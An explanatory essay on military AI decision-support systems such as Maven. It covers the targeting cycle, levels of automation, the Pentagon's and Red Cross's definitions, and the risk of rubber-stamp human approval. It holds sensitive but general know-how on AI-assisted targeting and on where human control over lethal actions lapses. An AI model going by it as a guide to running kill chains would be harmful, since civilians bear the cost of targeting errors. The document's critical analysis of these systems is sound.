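# Battlefield awareness systems as decision aids: showing commanders the options and leaving the choice to them

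## What a battlefield awareness system is and what it is for

A battlefield awareness system is software that combines reports from sensors, military units and intelligence services into one live picture of an area and shows it to an operation's commanders. Many of these systems also mark possible targets, estimate what an enemy may do next, rank ways to respond and draft orders to carry out the chosen response. When the software supplies information, predictions or recommendations and a person then decides, it is a decision aid, which militaries usually call an AI decision support system. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds. Ukraine has Delta, and Israel has Gospel and Lavender.

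*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes six functions of battlefield awareness systems. The software takes in all kinds of data and links them in one store. It uses that store to give users the information they need for their jobs, so an air defender sees airborne threats and a supply officer sees which units are about to run out of shells. Users can build their own displays, and authorised users elsewhere can work from the same store. The software exchanges data directly with older military systems, so nobody has to retype it. Finally, it automates many of the steps that follow a decision. In the US Army, for example, once a human approves, Maven sends the target information and the fire order to the artillery.

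### The need: more data than anyone can look at

Armed forces collect far more information than their analysts can review. According to *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024), US drones over the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of video by 2019, and people went through such footage by eye before the Pentagon began its Maven project in 2017. One person watching day and night would need about 450 years to view 4 million hours of video. Joseph Votel, the retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalled in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026) that his forces often left "a lot of information on the floor" because they had too few analysts.

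The other half of the problem is that the data sit in systems that are not connected. The US process for planning air strikes, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco follow in detail, takes 72 hours from the commander's guidance to the first aircraft of the day. In recent campaigns, staffs did most of the work on the target list in Excel and PowerPoint. Commands held different versions of the same list, nobody could keep them all current, and a mix-up between versions can lead to strikes on civilians or friendly troops. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of them watched General Tommy Franks lose patience when he had to wait three or four days to hit targets that his staff already had on file. They argue that fixing this requires better software, but that getting the data out of each unit's private spreadsheets is the harder part.

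### Situational awareness

Collecting data and understanding a battle are different things, and the standard account of the difference comes from the researcher Mica Endsley. Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, a report for the US Air Force, apply her three levels to combat:

- **Perceiving.** A commander notices what is there: aircraft, ground threats, friendly units, terrain.
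- **Understanding.** The commander puts these elements together and sees what they mean for the mission. Enemy aircraft in a certain pattern and place, for instance, give away something about their objective.
- **Projecting.** The commander foresees what will happen next, such as how those aircraft are likely to attack, and so gains time to choose a response.

A novice may perceive everything an expert perceives and still not understand it. Awareness in this sense also exists only in a person's head. An officer can misread a screen that shows all the right symbols, and Endsley and Jones warn that crews with different goals and experience may draw very different conclusions from the same data.

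Awareness matters so much because experienced officers seldom compare options. Endsley and Jones cite a 1993 study of 183 decisions by tactical commanders, who in 95% of cases recognised the type of situation and took the response that went with it. The evidence is old and concerns quick decisions by experts; long-range planning leaves more time to weigh alternatives. But if it holds, a mistake in the commander's picture of the battlefield passes almost directly into the decision, and a ranked menu of options requires commanders to work in a way that many of them do not under pressure.

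### One picture, and how a vehicle gets onto it

A common operational picture is a continuously updated display of friendly forces, enemy forces and terrain, shared by everyone connected to it. In *Roles of AI and Simulation for Military Decision Making*, Kerbusch, Keijser and Smit treat it as a model of the world that should include its uncertainties and assumptions, and that software can run forward in time to project what might happen.

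Suppose a truck is moving along a road. A drone's camera shows a vehicle, but the operator cannot tell whose it is. A radar detects something moving at 40 kilometres an hour and measures its position and speed well, but not its shape. A listening post intercepts a radio call from roughly the same place, and the speaker uses a call sign that analysts have linked to an enemy rocket unit. On separate displays, these reports are three weak clues. Fusion software compares their times, positions and speeds, finds that one object could account for all of them within each sensor's margin of error, and replaces them with one track. The track appears on the map as a symbol with a position, a heading, a probable identity and, in a well-designed system, a measure of confidence. The symbol moves as new reports arrive.

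The merged track is clearly useful, but it is an inference. If the radio was in another vehicle a few hundred metres behind, the track attaches a rocket unit's identity to a farmer's truck. Unless the display shows the uncertainty, everyone on the network sees an enemy launcher. Better sensors reduce this risk but don't remove it. Endsley and Jones point out that an enemy will deliberately feed false information into the system, and that commanders can have too much data and still lack the fact they need.

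### The observe–orient–decide–act loop

Most writing about these systems relies on a model of combat decisions by John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. The model is a loop of four steps, and the last feeds back into the first. The truck example can illustrate one pass through the loop.

To *observe* is to gather information. Software searches video, radar returns and intercepts for vehicles and labels them, while an analyst checks that the detections are real. To *orient* is to work out what the information means. Software can compare a truck's movements with what the enemy has done before and suggest that it is heading for a launch site. The analyst forms and tests explanations, including harmless ones, such as that the truck is carrying food. Endsley and Jones regard situational awareness as a fuller account of these first two steps. To *decide* is to pick a course of action. Software can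 simulate several and rank them, and the commander chooses one or chooses to wait. To *act* is to carry out the decision. Software formats and sends the order, a unit executes it, and the unit's reports start the next round.

The loop runs at every level at once, from a single crew to a theatre headquarters. Boyd's model is also a theory of how to win. The side that completes its loop faster acts on a situation while its opponent is still reacting to the previous one, so Endsley and Jones state the goal as shortening one's own loop and lengthening the enemy's. This creates the constant pressure for speed.

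### The targeting cycle

For attacks, armed forces follow a more formal sequence called the targeting cycle. People often call it the kill chain, especially when they mean its fast final steps. The US version has six phases, and the table uses their names from a Joint Chiefs of Staff training guide.

| Phase | What software can do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. End state and commander's objectives | Simulate scenarios and likely enemy responses | Set the purpose of the operation and its limits |
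| 2. Target development and prioritization | Search all sources for candidates, map how they depend on each other, rank them | Vet each candidate, correct the ranking, ask for missing intelligence |
| 3. Capabilities analysis | Match weapons and other means to targets, simulate the results | Judge whether the match makes sense and what could go wrong |
| 4. Commander's decision and force assignment | Spread scarce aircraft and weapons across the targets | The commander gives final approval to the targets |
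| 5. Mission planning and force execution | Draft detailed orders, follow progress, offer changes | Plan the mission, confirm the target's identity, carry out the strike |
| 6. Targeting assessment | Gather evidence of damage, suggest explanations | Judge whether the strike worked and whether to repeat it |

Much of the software column comes from Kerbusch and colleagues, who describe what AI could contribute and don't claim that any army has fielded all of it. In their example, a commander wants to cut off an enemy's income from oil. Analysts must identify the wells, refineries, pipelines, roads and perhaps the people that keep the oil moving. An algorithm could map these from imagery and intercepts and calculate which strike would help the mission most. Kerbusch and colleagues see a particular benefit in finding targets that are counterintuitive yet highly effective. Human reviewers will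 also find these targets the hardest to check, because they have little experience to compare them with.

The six phases suit targets that planners know about days ahead. For a target that appears without warning, such as a truck, forces use a shorter sequence, which a U.S. Army manual calls "find, fix, track, target, engage and assess". They detect the object, establish where and what it is, keep it in view, choose a weapon and get approval, strike, and look at the result. Italy, in a reservation to NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine, holds that forces obtain positive identification of such targets at the "fix" step. If a radar echo and a radio call are wrongly attributed to the same object, the error affects identification at this step, before anyone has discussed a weapon.

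Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, sketch how a decision aid might handle the later steps. An analyst selects a target from a ranked list that gives each entry's confidence level, sources and estimated harm to civilians. The software proposes combinations of aircraft and munitions. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for new options that use only what is already in the area. The available munition has a larger blast radius, so the software raises its estimate of civilian harm. An officer, the commander and a military lawyer must then weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to people nearby. The design leaves this judgment to them, and no calculation can settle it.

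### In, on and out of the loop

Another set of terms describes how much a machine may do without a person.

With a **human in the loop**, nothing happens until a person approves the particular action. Maven's fire orders work this way. With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Air-defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis can work this way when operators switch on an automatic mode, which engages incoming missiles and aircraft. With a **human out of the loop**, nobody approves the action or is in a position to stop it. Ross Coffman, a retired US general, gave Task & Purpose the example of a sensor that detects movement and a weapon that automatically fires at it. Traditional landmines are another example.

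These labels describe a mode of operation more than a machine, since the crew of an air-defence battery can change the mode with a switch. They also leave out how well the person does the job. An officer who presses "approve" after two seconds is as much in the loop as one who studies the target for an hour. Nadibaidze and colleagues make the same point and add that a real operation links many people and programs. The officer who approves the strike on the truck may never learn that software matched a radio call to the wrong vehicle several steps earlier and that nobody reviewed the match.

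### What Admiral Cooper promised

US Central Command uses these systems, and its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, summarized the philosophy behind them in a video about the campaign against Iran. He released it on 11 March 2026, eleven days after the United States launched Operation Epic Fury. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", he said, and also on what not to shoot and when. He added that AI tools can turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026).

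In the sentence about humans, Cooper commits his command to giving a person the last word on each use of force. He does not say who or what compiles the list of candidates, how much of the underlying evidence the person sees, or how long the person has to decide. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that the software has already framed the choice by the time a person makes it.

The claim about speed covers all the work done before the commander decides. Staff spent some of those hours retyping coordinates and hunting for the current version of a slide, and cutting that time does no harm. In other hours, an analyst looked for a second source or a colleague raised an objection. When the work takes only seconds, there is no time for such checks unless somebody deliberately puts them back.

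The two promises are compatible if commanders use the time they save to scrutinise each target more closely, but they conflict if commanders use it on more targets. Cooper's account leans towards speed, since he said that the tools let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", and by then his forces had hit more than 5,500 targets, about 500 a day. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that critics at a hearing in Washington that September feared targeting could outpace human checking. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn declaration that Task & Purpose confirmed that, with the help of AI, US forces sent munitions against 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, or about one every three minutes. That average doesn't show how long any one person looked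 at any one target, because many teams work in parallel and planners may have prepared some of the targets long before the war.

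## Where a decision aid ends and an automated decision begins

Admiral Cooper's promise that humans make the final decision means little without a way to tell a human decision from a machine's. A simple test is what happens when the person does nothing. Suppose software has marked the truck from the earlier example as an enemy rocket launcher. If the operator then walks away from the screen, a decision aid will not cause anyone to fire at the truck, but an automated decision-maker will lead to a shot unless somebody steps in.

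A system is a decision aid for a given action if the action follows only when a person chooses it in that particular case. It is an automated decision-maker if its output triggers the action without a person deciding on that case. Each action has to be classified separately because one program can be a decision aid for strikes and an automated decision-maker for smaller things, such as turning a drone's camera towards a new detection. The person must decide on the particular case because even an automated action follows from some earlier human decision. An officer who switches an air-defence battery to automatic in the morning may have to answer for that decision, but she made it about whatever might fly in that day and did not decide to shoot at the particular aircraft that appeared at noon.

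### Ten levels of automation

Engineers worked out the steps between full human control and full automation long before the current software existed. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, drew up a ten-level scale for remotely operated machines that work under the sea. Faults are expensive there, and they favoured adding modest computer help while people kept the planning and the decisions. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens restated the scale in 2000, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, roughly as follows:

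1. The computer gives no help. The person makes every decision and carries it out.
2. The computer offers a complete set of alternatives.
3. The computer narrows the set to a few.
4. The computer suggests one alternative.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts and always informs the person afterwards.
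8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
9. The computer acts, and its own program determines whether to inform the person.
10. The computer decides everything and acts without regard to the person.

A decision aid becomes an automated decision-maker between levels 5 and 6. If the operator doesn't respond, a level 5 system takes no action, but a level 6 system goes ahead. The levels above 6 differ mainly in what the operator learns afterward.

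### Four stages, each with its own degree of automation

A single scale of automation grades who makes the choice and who carries it out, but not how much of the information the computer gathered and interpreted beforehand. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens therefore split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can set the level of automation separately for each stage, from fully manual to fully automatic.

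The stages roughly correspond to the steps of the observe–orient–decide–act loop. For instance, linking the truck's radar track to a radio call is part of the analysis stage, and choosing artillery to strike the truck is part of the selection stage.

A common operational picture can automate almost all information acquisition and analysis while leaving every later step to people. Software produces the symbols, officers decide whether any of them calls for action, and soldiers act. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use the common operational picture as an example of an AI system that neither recommends nor decides on a course of action. They concede that the picture influences the commander, but so does every other piece of information a commander reads.

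A machine's sophistication is a poor guide to whether it makes the decision. When Maven sends a fire order to the artillery after a human approves it, the steps before and after the choice are automated, but a person makes the choice. A landmine only registers pressure, yet it explodes under whoever steps on it, without anyone choosing that person.

Decision aids are also used in the selection stage. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, count the ranking of courses of action as decision support. They treat software inside weapons, including guidance for the last stretch of a flight, as a separate subject with its own problems. One of their examples of decision support is Palantir's MetaConstellation, which runs image recognition and text analysis on data from satellites, radars and social media. Palantir claims that the system also alerts operators when conditions they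 set in advance are met. Such an alert leaves the response open, but it influences what a busy officer pays attention to.

### The Pentagon's definitions and the Red Cross's

The most widely cited official definitions come from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), a directive on how the US military develops and uses such weapons. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". The 2012 version had "human operator", and the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that "human" had been removed. The change makes little difference, since the new text defines an operator as a person.

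The directive classes a weapon with an override button as an "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system". It still counts the weapon as autonomous because it can pick and attack targets with no further input.

A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. It may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and guide itself to the target, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target, or a specific group of targets, "for engagement", so software in such a weapon may identify a truck as a probable launcher without selecting it as a target. Only a person may make that selection.

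Just Security's July 2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, roughly equates the semi-autonomous category with the more familiar term "human in the loop" and the operator-supervised category with "human on the loop". It also shows how heavily the classification depends on the word "intended". The drone maker Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission by itself under a supervising operator, yet its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target. The same aircraft could be autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on the software settings and the orders its users follow.

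The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, starts with the decision aid rather than the weapon. Its *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a study by Arthur Holland Michel which opens with the organisation's own observations, defines decision support systems as computerised tools whose analyses, recommendations and predictions inform human decisions. This definition includes a program that advises on whom to detain and for how long, whereas the directive covers only weapon systems.

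The ICRC also requires people to make the legal determinations, such as whether a person or object is a lawful target and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. An operator who clicks on the top entry of a list without forming her own view on whether the attack is lawful has selected a target in the Pentagon's sense but has not met the ICRC's requirement.

### Six cases

| Case | Stages the machine holds | What the person chooses | If the person does nothing |
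|---|---|---|---|
| Map of detections | Acquiring, analysing | Whether to act, on what and how | No strike |
| Ranked list of targets | Acquiring, analysing, part of selecting | One entry or none | No strike |
| Single recommendation | Acquiring, analysing, most of selecting | Yes or no | No strike |
| Recommendation that runs unless vetoed | All four | Only whether to stop it | Strike |
| Weapon that guides itself to the operator's target | Carrying out | The target, before launch | No launch |
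| Defensive gun in automatic mode | All four | When and where to switch it on, and whether to stop it | The gun fires |

The map leaves the most choice to the officer, who may respond to the truck's symbol by calling for a strike, sending a drone for a closer look or ignoring it. But somebody has already decided what the map will show. If the software draws a symbol only for detections with a confidence of at least 80 per cent, the officer will not see a launcher detected at 79 per cent.

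Ranking targets automates part of the selection, because any ranking needs a rule for trading one thing against another. For example, a hypothetical rule might score each target by its military value minus *w* times the expected civilian deaths. Target A has a value of 10 and two expected deaths, and target B has a value of 7 and 0.5 expected deaths. With *w* = 1, A scores 8 and B scores 6.5, so A comes first. With *w* = 3, A scores 4 and B scores 5.5, so B comes first. The order changes at *w* = 2. The commander is free to take either target, but whoever set *w*, perhaps a contractor's engineer a year earlier, has already made a moral judgement on the commander's behalf, and the commander cannot disagree with it if the system doesn't show *w*.

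When a system shows only one recommendation, the commander has to think of alternatives unaided. The ICRC gives the example of a system that predicts with 85 per cent confidence that a vehicle is an enemy battle tank and recommends long-range artillery as the best response. The human still chooses, but only whether to accept or reject the recommendation. At level 4 of the scale somebody must still write the order, while at level 5 a click is enough.

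If the system carries out the same recommendation unless the operator vetoes it, it is making an automated decision. The screen may look the same except for a countdown. The operator can still prevent a strike but no longer has to authorise one, so if the countdown runs out unanswered, the system launches a strike that no person selected. Under the directive's definitions, a weapon that works this way is autonomous but supervised.

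A human chooses more with the self-guiding weapon than with the veto system, even though the weapon looks more autonomous because it flies off and can't necessarily be called back. According to Just Security, the operator of early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small drone that carries a warhead, flew it for most of the mission and selected the target, and the guidance could keep pursuing that target if the radio link failed. The Department of Defense counts "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous only if the crew follows procedures that maximize the chance that, when the missile's seeker switches on, the only targets in its field of view are ones the operator selected. If the truck has driven off and a bus has taken its place, that condition fails, and the weapon may home in on something nobody chose.

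A defensive gun in automatic mode, guarding a base against rockets, performs all four stages itself. It detects an incoming object, classifies it, selects it and fires, often before a person could read the display. The operator decides when to switch the mode on and which sector it covers. The gun is an automated decision-maker by any reasonable definition, but it is among the less controversial cases, since it targets objects and covers a small area for a limited purpose. The directive exempts supervised systems of this kind from its extra senior review when they defend bases, vehicles or ships by shooting at equipment, such as incoming missiles. The line between a decision aid and an automated decision therefore marks where the decision is made, not whether the system is acceptable.

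Outsiders often cannot tell whether a system aided a decision or made it. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described the use of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone, without a data link to an operator, against retreating fighters in Libya. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer disputes this and says that a human operator performs its precision strikes. Wreckage won't settle such a dispute, because the answer depends on the drone's settings and on what the crew did before launch.

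### Is it only a matter of degree?

Hepworth and colleagues report general agreement in the literature that autonomy is a spectrum of capabilities, which suggests an objection to drawing any line. A veto system with a ten-minute countdown, during which two officers study every recommendation, would involve far more human judgement than an approval system whose operator clicks "yes" after one second. Yet the veto system would fall on the autonomous side of the line. If human judgement is what matters, the line seems to be in the wrong place.

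The example is sound, but it shows only that the line between a decision aid and an automated decision, like the labels "in the loop" and "on the loop", doesn't measure how well people judge. Judgement, time, attention and knowledge all vary by degree, but when nobody answers a prompt, the weapon either fires or doesn't, and a designer has to choose which.

Differences of degree cause more trouble in deciding what counts as selecting a target. An operator may select one truck, a convoy of six, every launcher in a valley, or every truck in the province. Each instruction is slightly wider than the one before, and by the last, the operator has allowed the weapon to search for its own targets. To prevent this, the directive requires a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and rules out general classes, such as a model of tank.

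Just Security objects that the directive does not specify how tightly bounded a target group must be. In its example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. The directive does not make clear whether the drones may now search the area for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. A person chose the formation, but software would have to work out which tanks were part of it, and a mistake there would be a mistake in selecting targets.

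### Does the filter make the decision?

The other objection is that the line is valid but comes too late. A commander can choose only from what the screen shows, and software determines what that is, so much of the decision is made before the commander looks. If sensors pick up 1,000 vehicles in a district, the software puts 20 on a target list and the commander approves ten, then the software has rejected 980 vehicles and the commander only ten.

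Holland Michel notes in his study for the ICRC that targeting used to consist of many separate steps, with people involved in each. If one program merges them into a single output, the remaining human can only approve or reject a plan. That person is really deciding whether to trust the program, and this becomes harder to judge with every step the program takes over. Wood and colleagues also warn, on psychological grounds, that the way a system frames a choice can itself undermine careful judgement.

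No general has ever read all the reports, and staff officers have always decided what the general sees. But a general can ask a staff officer why a target is on the list and what the officer left out. Those answers are harder to get from machine-learning software. The ICRC contrasts such software with older rule-based programs, which always give the same output for the same input and are easier to explain. A machine-learning system builds its own rules from training data, and its users may have no practical way to inspect the assumptions in those rules.

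Rejecting 980 vehicles is also less dangerous than filtering the evidence about the 20 that remain. Dropping a vehicle from a target list protects it, at least from this strike. It can let a real launcher escape, which may lead to deaths elsewhere, but it cannot by itself get the driver of a farm truck killed. Filtered evidence can lead a commander to approve a strike on a target that the full record would have cleared. For example, the software may have records of a radio intercept and a month of bread deliveries, while the entry on the list includes only the intercept.

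Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished software that sorts or highlights information, which leaves the raw data visible, from software that filters it, which may remove some of the data from view. A commander can scroll down to find an item that was ranked too low, but can't recover one that nobody knows was left out.

The objection is right that the software makes part of the decision, and that part can be large. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, now that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 has ordered an update of the directive. That would bring the filters under the same policy as the missiles. It would also blur a useful difference by putting a program that only draws a map in the same category as a gun that fires by itself.

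### What a required human act changes

Even when software has done most of the selecting, it matters whether a person must approve each strike before it happens. Suppose a system issues a recommendation every 20 seconds and a careful operator needs a minute to check each one. In an hour she receives 180 and can check 60. If each strike needs her approval, the other 120 do not happen. If each goes ahead unless she vetoes it within seconds, up to 120 happen unchecked. Likewise, if a fault floods her screen with false targets or jamming cuts her link to the system, strikes that need her approval stop, while those that go ahead unless vetoed continue.

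This protection has a drawback, because some of the 120 may have been real launchers about to fire. It also depends on the operator refusing to speed up. If she starts approving recommendations as fast as they arrive, her approval is still required but no longer provides the protection.

The ICRC holds that individuals and their commanders are responsible for judging whether an attack is lawful and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine. When a system waits for approval, a known person has to make that judgement about a known target. With an automatic system, investigators have to go back to whoever switched it on, who may have known nothing about the person it killed. But the ICRC does not treat approval as enough. It warns that decision support can make it harder to hold individuals criminally responsible, and it considers a legal assessment that relies solely on one system's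 output unlikely to meet the obligation to use all available information.

The US military is considering crossing this line. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026, describes a revision of US targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved that April without announcing it. The revised doctrine describes humans as initiating actions in current practice, and envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If "actions" includes strikes, that is a step from level 5 to level 6 or beyond, but the word could also cover lesser things, such as sending a drone to look at a truck. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That statement is compatible with the doctrine because it was about current systems, while the quoted phrase refers to future ones.

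## How the Maven Smart System turns data into strike options

In the uses the Pentagon has shown in public, the Maven Smart System is a decision aid, because a strike happens only if someone orders it. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reconstructs how the system works from those demonstrations, unpublished Palantir documents, and Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's 2026 book, *Project Maven*. The demonstrations and documents come from people who want the software to look good. Manson's book is the main check on them because she also interviewed the project's opponents.

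As the truck from the earlier examples becomes a target, it goes through all six functions that Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe, though not quite in the order they give.

### Ingesting the data

US Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to Manson, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has grown a lot since. The sources include drone video, several kinds of radar, satellite images, intercepted signals and written reports. Officials say the system also processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

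Before Maven, an analyst might have compared printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran Project Maven at its founding, said that his people spent 97 per cent of their time getting the data together and 3 per cent analysing it. Those figures are probably estimates, but they help explain why soldiers might want the software even if it contained no AI. The drone video, radar track and radio call relating to a truck, for example, now appear on one map, and the analyst can switch between them without leaving the program.

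Adding a data source is also quick. In his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026), submitted to a House subcommittee in May, Pentagon AI chief Cameron Stanley says his teams met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours during the Iran war. Checking a new source's age or reliability can take much longer than connecting it.

### Generating a detection

Computer-vision models, trained on large numbers of labelled pictures, search the video and images for military objects. When a model finds one, the system draws a yellow box around it on the user's screen. The map outlines friendly forces, schools, hospitals and other no-strike sites in blue, but a school missing from the data gets no outline.

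An analyst then confirms or rejects the label, a step CSIS calls quick and straightforward. Confirming "truck" only checks that the box contains a truck. The claim that the truck belongs to an enemy rocket unit rests on the radio call, and the analyst can't test it by rewatching the video.

The labels are more accurate when the scene closely resembles the training pictures. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a model trained on European or winter scenes that then has to find tanks in a desert. They add that such models can produce wrong labels with high confidence scores. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the unit that did most to develop Maven for artillery, once noticed an algorithm performing worse as the weather changed and worked with the developers to improve it. They could notice the decline because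 they were still comparing the algorithm's boxes with the pictures.

Not everyone keeps doing that. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but came to trust it, and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the software had flagged each target. This is one man's experience, and nobody has published how many of the targets he accepted were mistakes. But a person working that way is unlikely to notice when conditions worsen.

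### Ranking the ways to strike

Once the truck's detection is confirmed, a user can select the truck and ask what could hit it. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* calls Maven's tool for this the AI Asset Tasking Recommender. An asset is anything that can carry out the strike, such as an armed drone or an artillery battery. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, the user sees the assets in the area and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel, and an algorithm can propose and rank them.

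The real ranking formula is not public. The following one is invented, and leaves out distance to keep the arithmetic short:

Score = w₁(1 − t/20) + w₂f

Here *t* is the number of minutes an asset needs to strike the truck, and *f* is its fuel margin, the fraction of its fuel it would not need. The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1 and set how much speed and fuel matter. Asset A can strike in 6 minutes with a fuel margin of 0.10, and asset B can strike in 14 minutes with a margin of 0.45. If speed gets a weight of 0.7, A scores 0.7 × (1 − 6/20) + 0.3 × 0.10, which is 0.52.

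| Weight on speed | Weight on fuel | Score of A | Score of B | Top of the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.345 | A |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.405 | B |

As in the earlier ranking of targets, the weights determine the order. Here, the two assets tie when the weight on speed is about 0.47. A user who sees only the order can't tell whether A is far better than B or only slightly better.

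Neither score depends on whether the truck is a launcher, so the formula would rank the aircraft in the same order if the truck were a delivery van. It also counts B's longer flight only as a disadvantage, though the extra eight minutes would give the analyst more time to watch where the truck goes.

The list does not include "wait and keep watching." It contains only assets, each with a time to strike, a fuel margin and a score. Users can still wait, but they have to think of it themselves while looking at a screen full of ways to attack. A designer could add a permanent row for waiting, with estimates of how long the truck will stay in view and how long each weapon will remain in range. CSIS's account of the demonstrations mentions no such row.

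### Sending the order and watching the result

After choosing an option, the user can order the strike in the same program that displayed the detection. In the 18th Airborne Corps' version, the software sends the request up the chain of command for approval. If the weapon is artillery, Maven then connects to the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System, the older program the Army and Marines use to control their guns. Maven reads the state of each battery from that system and, after the approval, automatically sends the fire order back to it.

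The user watches the strike on the drone feed, and Maven can store the damage assessment for later planners. If the strike hit a farmer's truck that had been mistaken for a launcher, and the assessment covers only whether the vehicle burned, the record will show a destroyed launcher. The next analyst will then work from data that includes the mistake.

Maven shows each user a picture based on their role and clearance, so allies can work on the same map without seeing everything on it. Stanley's statement describes one view shared by users from troops in the field to the president. Sharing a view greatly reduces the need for briefings, but five officers who agree about the truck may all be looking at the same symbol, so their agreement may add no evidence.

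The remaining function, *enabling* users to make their own tools, has probably done much to spread the software. The Marines replaced their manual situation reports with a Maven application, and several headquarters under three- and four-star officers brief from the live screen instead of from slides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say that users of such systems can also redesign the workflow, for instance by running steps in parallel instead of in sequence. One headquarters could require a second analyst's review before every approval, while another with the same software could let the approval go ahead during the review.

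### What language models added

Computer vision finds objects in pictures. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, let Maven's users ask questions in ordinary English and search material that no one has time to read. Sean Batir, a former technology chief of the government's Maven programme, told Manson that these models can find patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections. He also said that they help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible courses of action. An analyst might ask where the truck has stopped in the past month and whether other vehicles have followed the same route.

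Palantir's documents describe one tool for working with uploaded files, another for building assistants that use a unit's own data, and a third for building small programs without writing code. Another tool helps staff decide what they may release to allies. The Pentagon told Breaking Defense, for *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* (2026), that Maven can draft summaries of intelligence reports and potential courses of action, but declined to give examples from the Iran conflict. The underlying model has been Anthropic's Claude, which the Pentagon moved to replace in 2026 after a dispute with the company.

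Use rose steeply during the war, at one point reaching about 20 billion tokens a day (a token is a word or part of one). Stanley put the number of Maven users at over 50,000, which works out to about 400,000 tokens a day per user. Breaking Defense says that a heavy individual user, such as someone writing code with AI, uses at most 250,000. So automated jobs that sift documents probably processed most of the text, with people typing or reading fairly little of it.

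A summary can leave out evidence, just as an entry on a target list can, and the omission is harder to spot than a wrong yellow box. To find it, someone has to check the summary against the original reports, which takes up the time the summary was meant to save.

Analysts must still validate the labels, and officers must approve strikes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco also think AI is unlikely to be reliable at choosing weapons and planning detailed air strike missions, so they leave those tasks to experienced personnel. They are more optimistic about assigning several hundred planned missions to the available aircraft, which resembles the scheduling that parcel companies do every day. They expect software to produce a draft in minutes, which people then review for a few hours. The asset ranking in the demonstrations is a small version of this scheduling problem. It finds nearby assets that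 are able to strike, which is easier than predicting whether a particular bomb at a particular angle will also destroy a neighboring house.

### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven is that it lets 20 people do the work of 2,000. It comes from Probasco, whose team interviewed members of the 18th Airborne Corps and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and attended one development exercise. She reports that the corps matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's urgent-target cell, which was reputed to be the most efficient in US military history.

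The comparison is between an exercise and a war. The corps tested Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which begins with simulations and ends with units firing live rounds at practice targets. Soldiers go through the real steps of finding, checking and approving targets and firing on them, but no families live next to the practice targets, and an error kills nobody.

The two numbers may not measure the same thing either. Probasco wrote that the corps had roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, whereas the 2003 cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". This compares the members of one cell with everyone who supported another. It also leaves out the engineers from at least 21 companies who helped build and adjust the software. When she and Mikolic-Torreira repeated the claim in 2026, they described it as a reduction from 2,000 to 20 in the number of people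 needed for the work.

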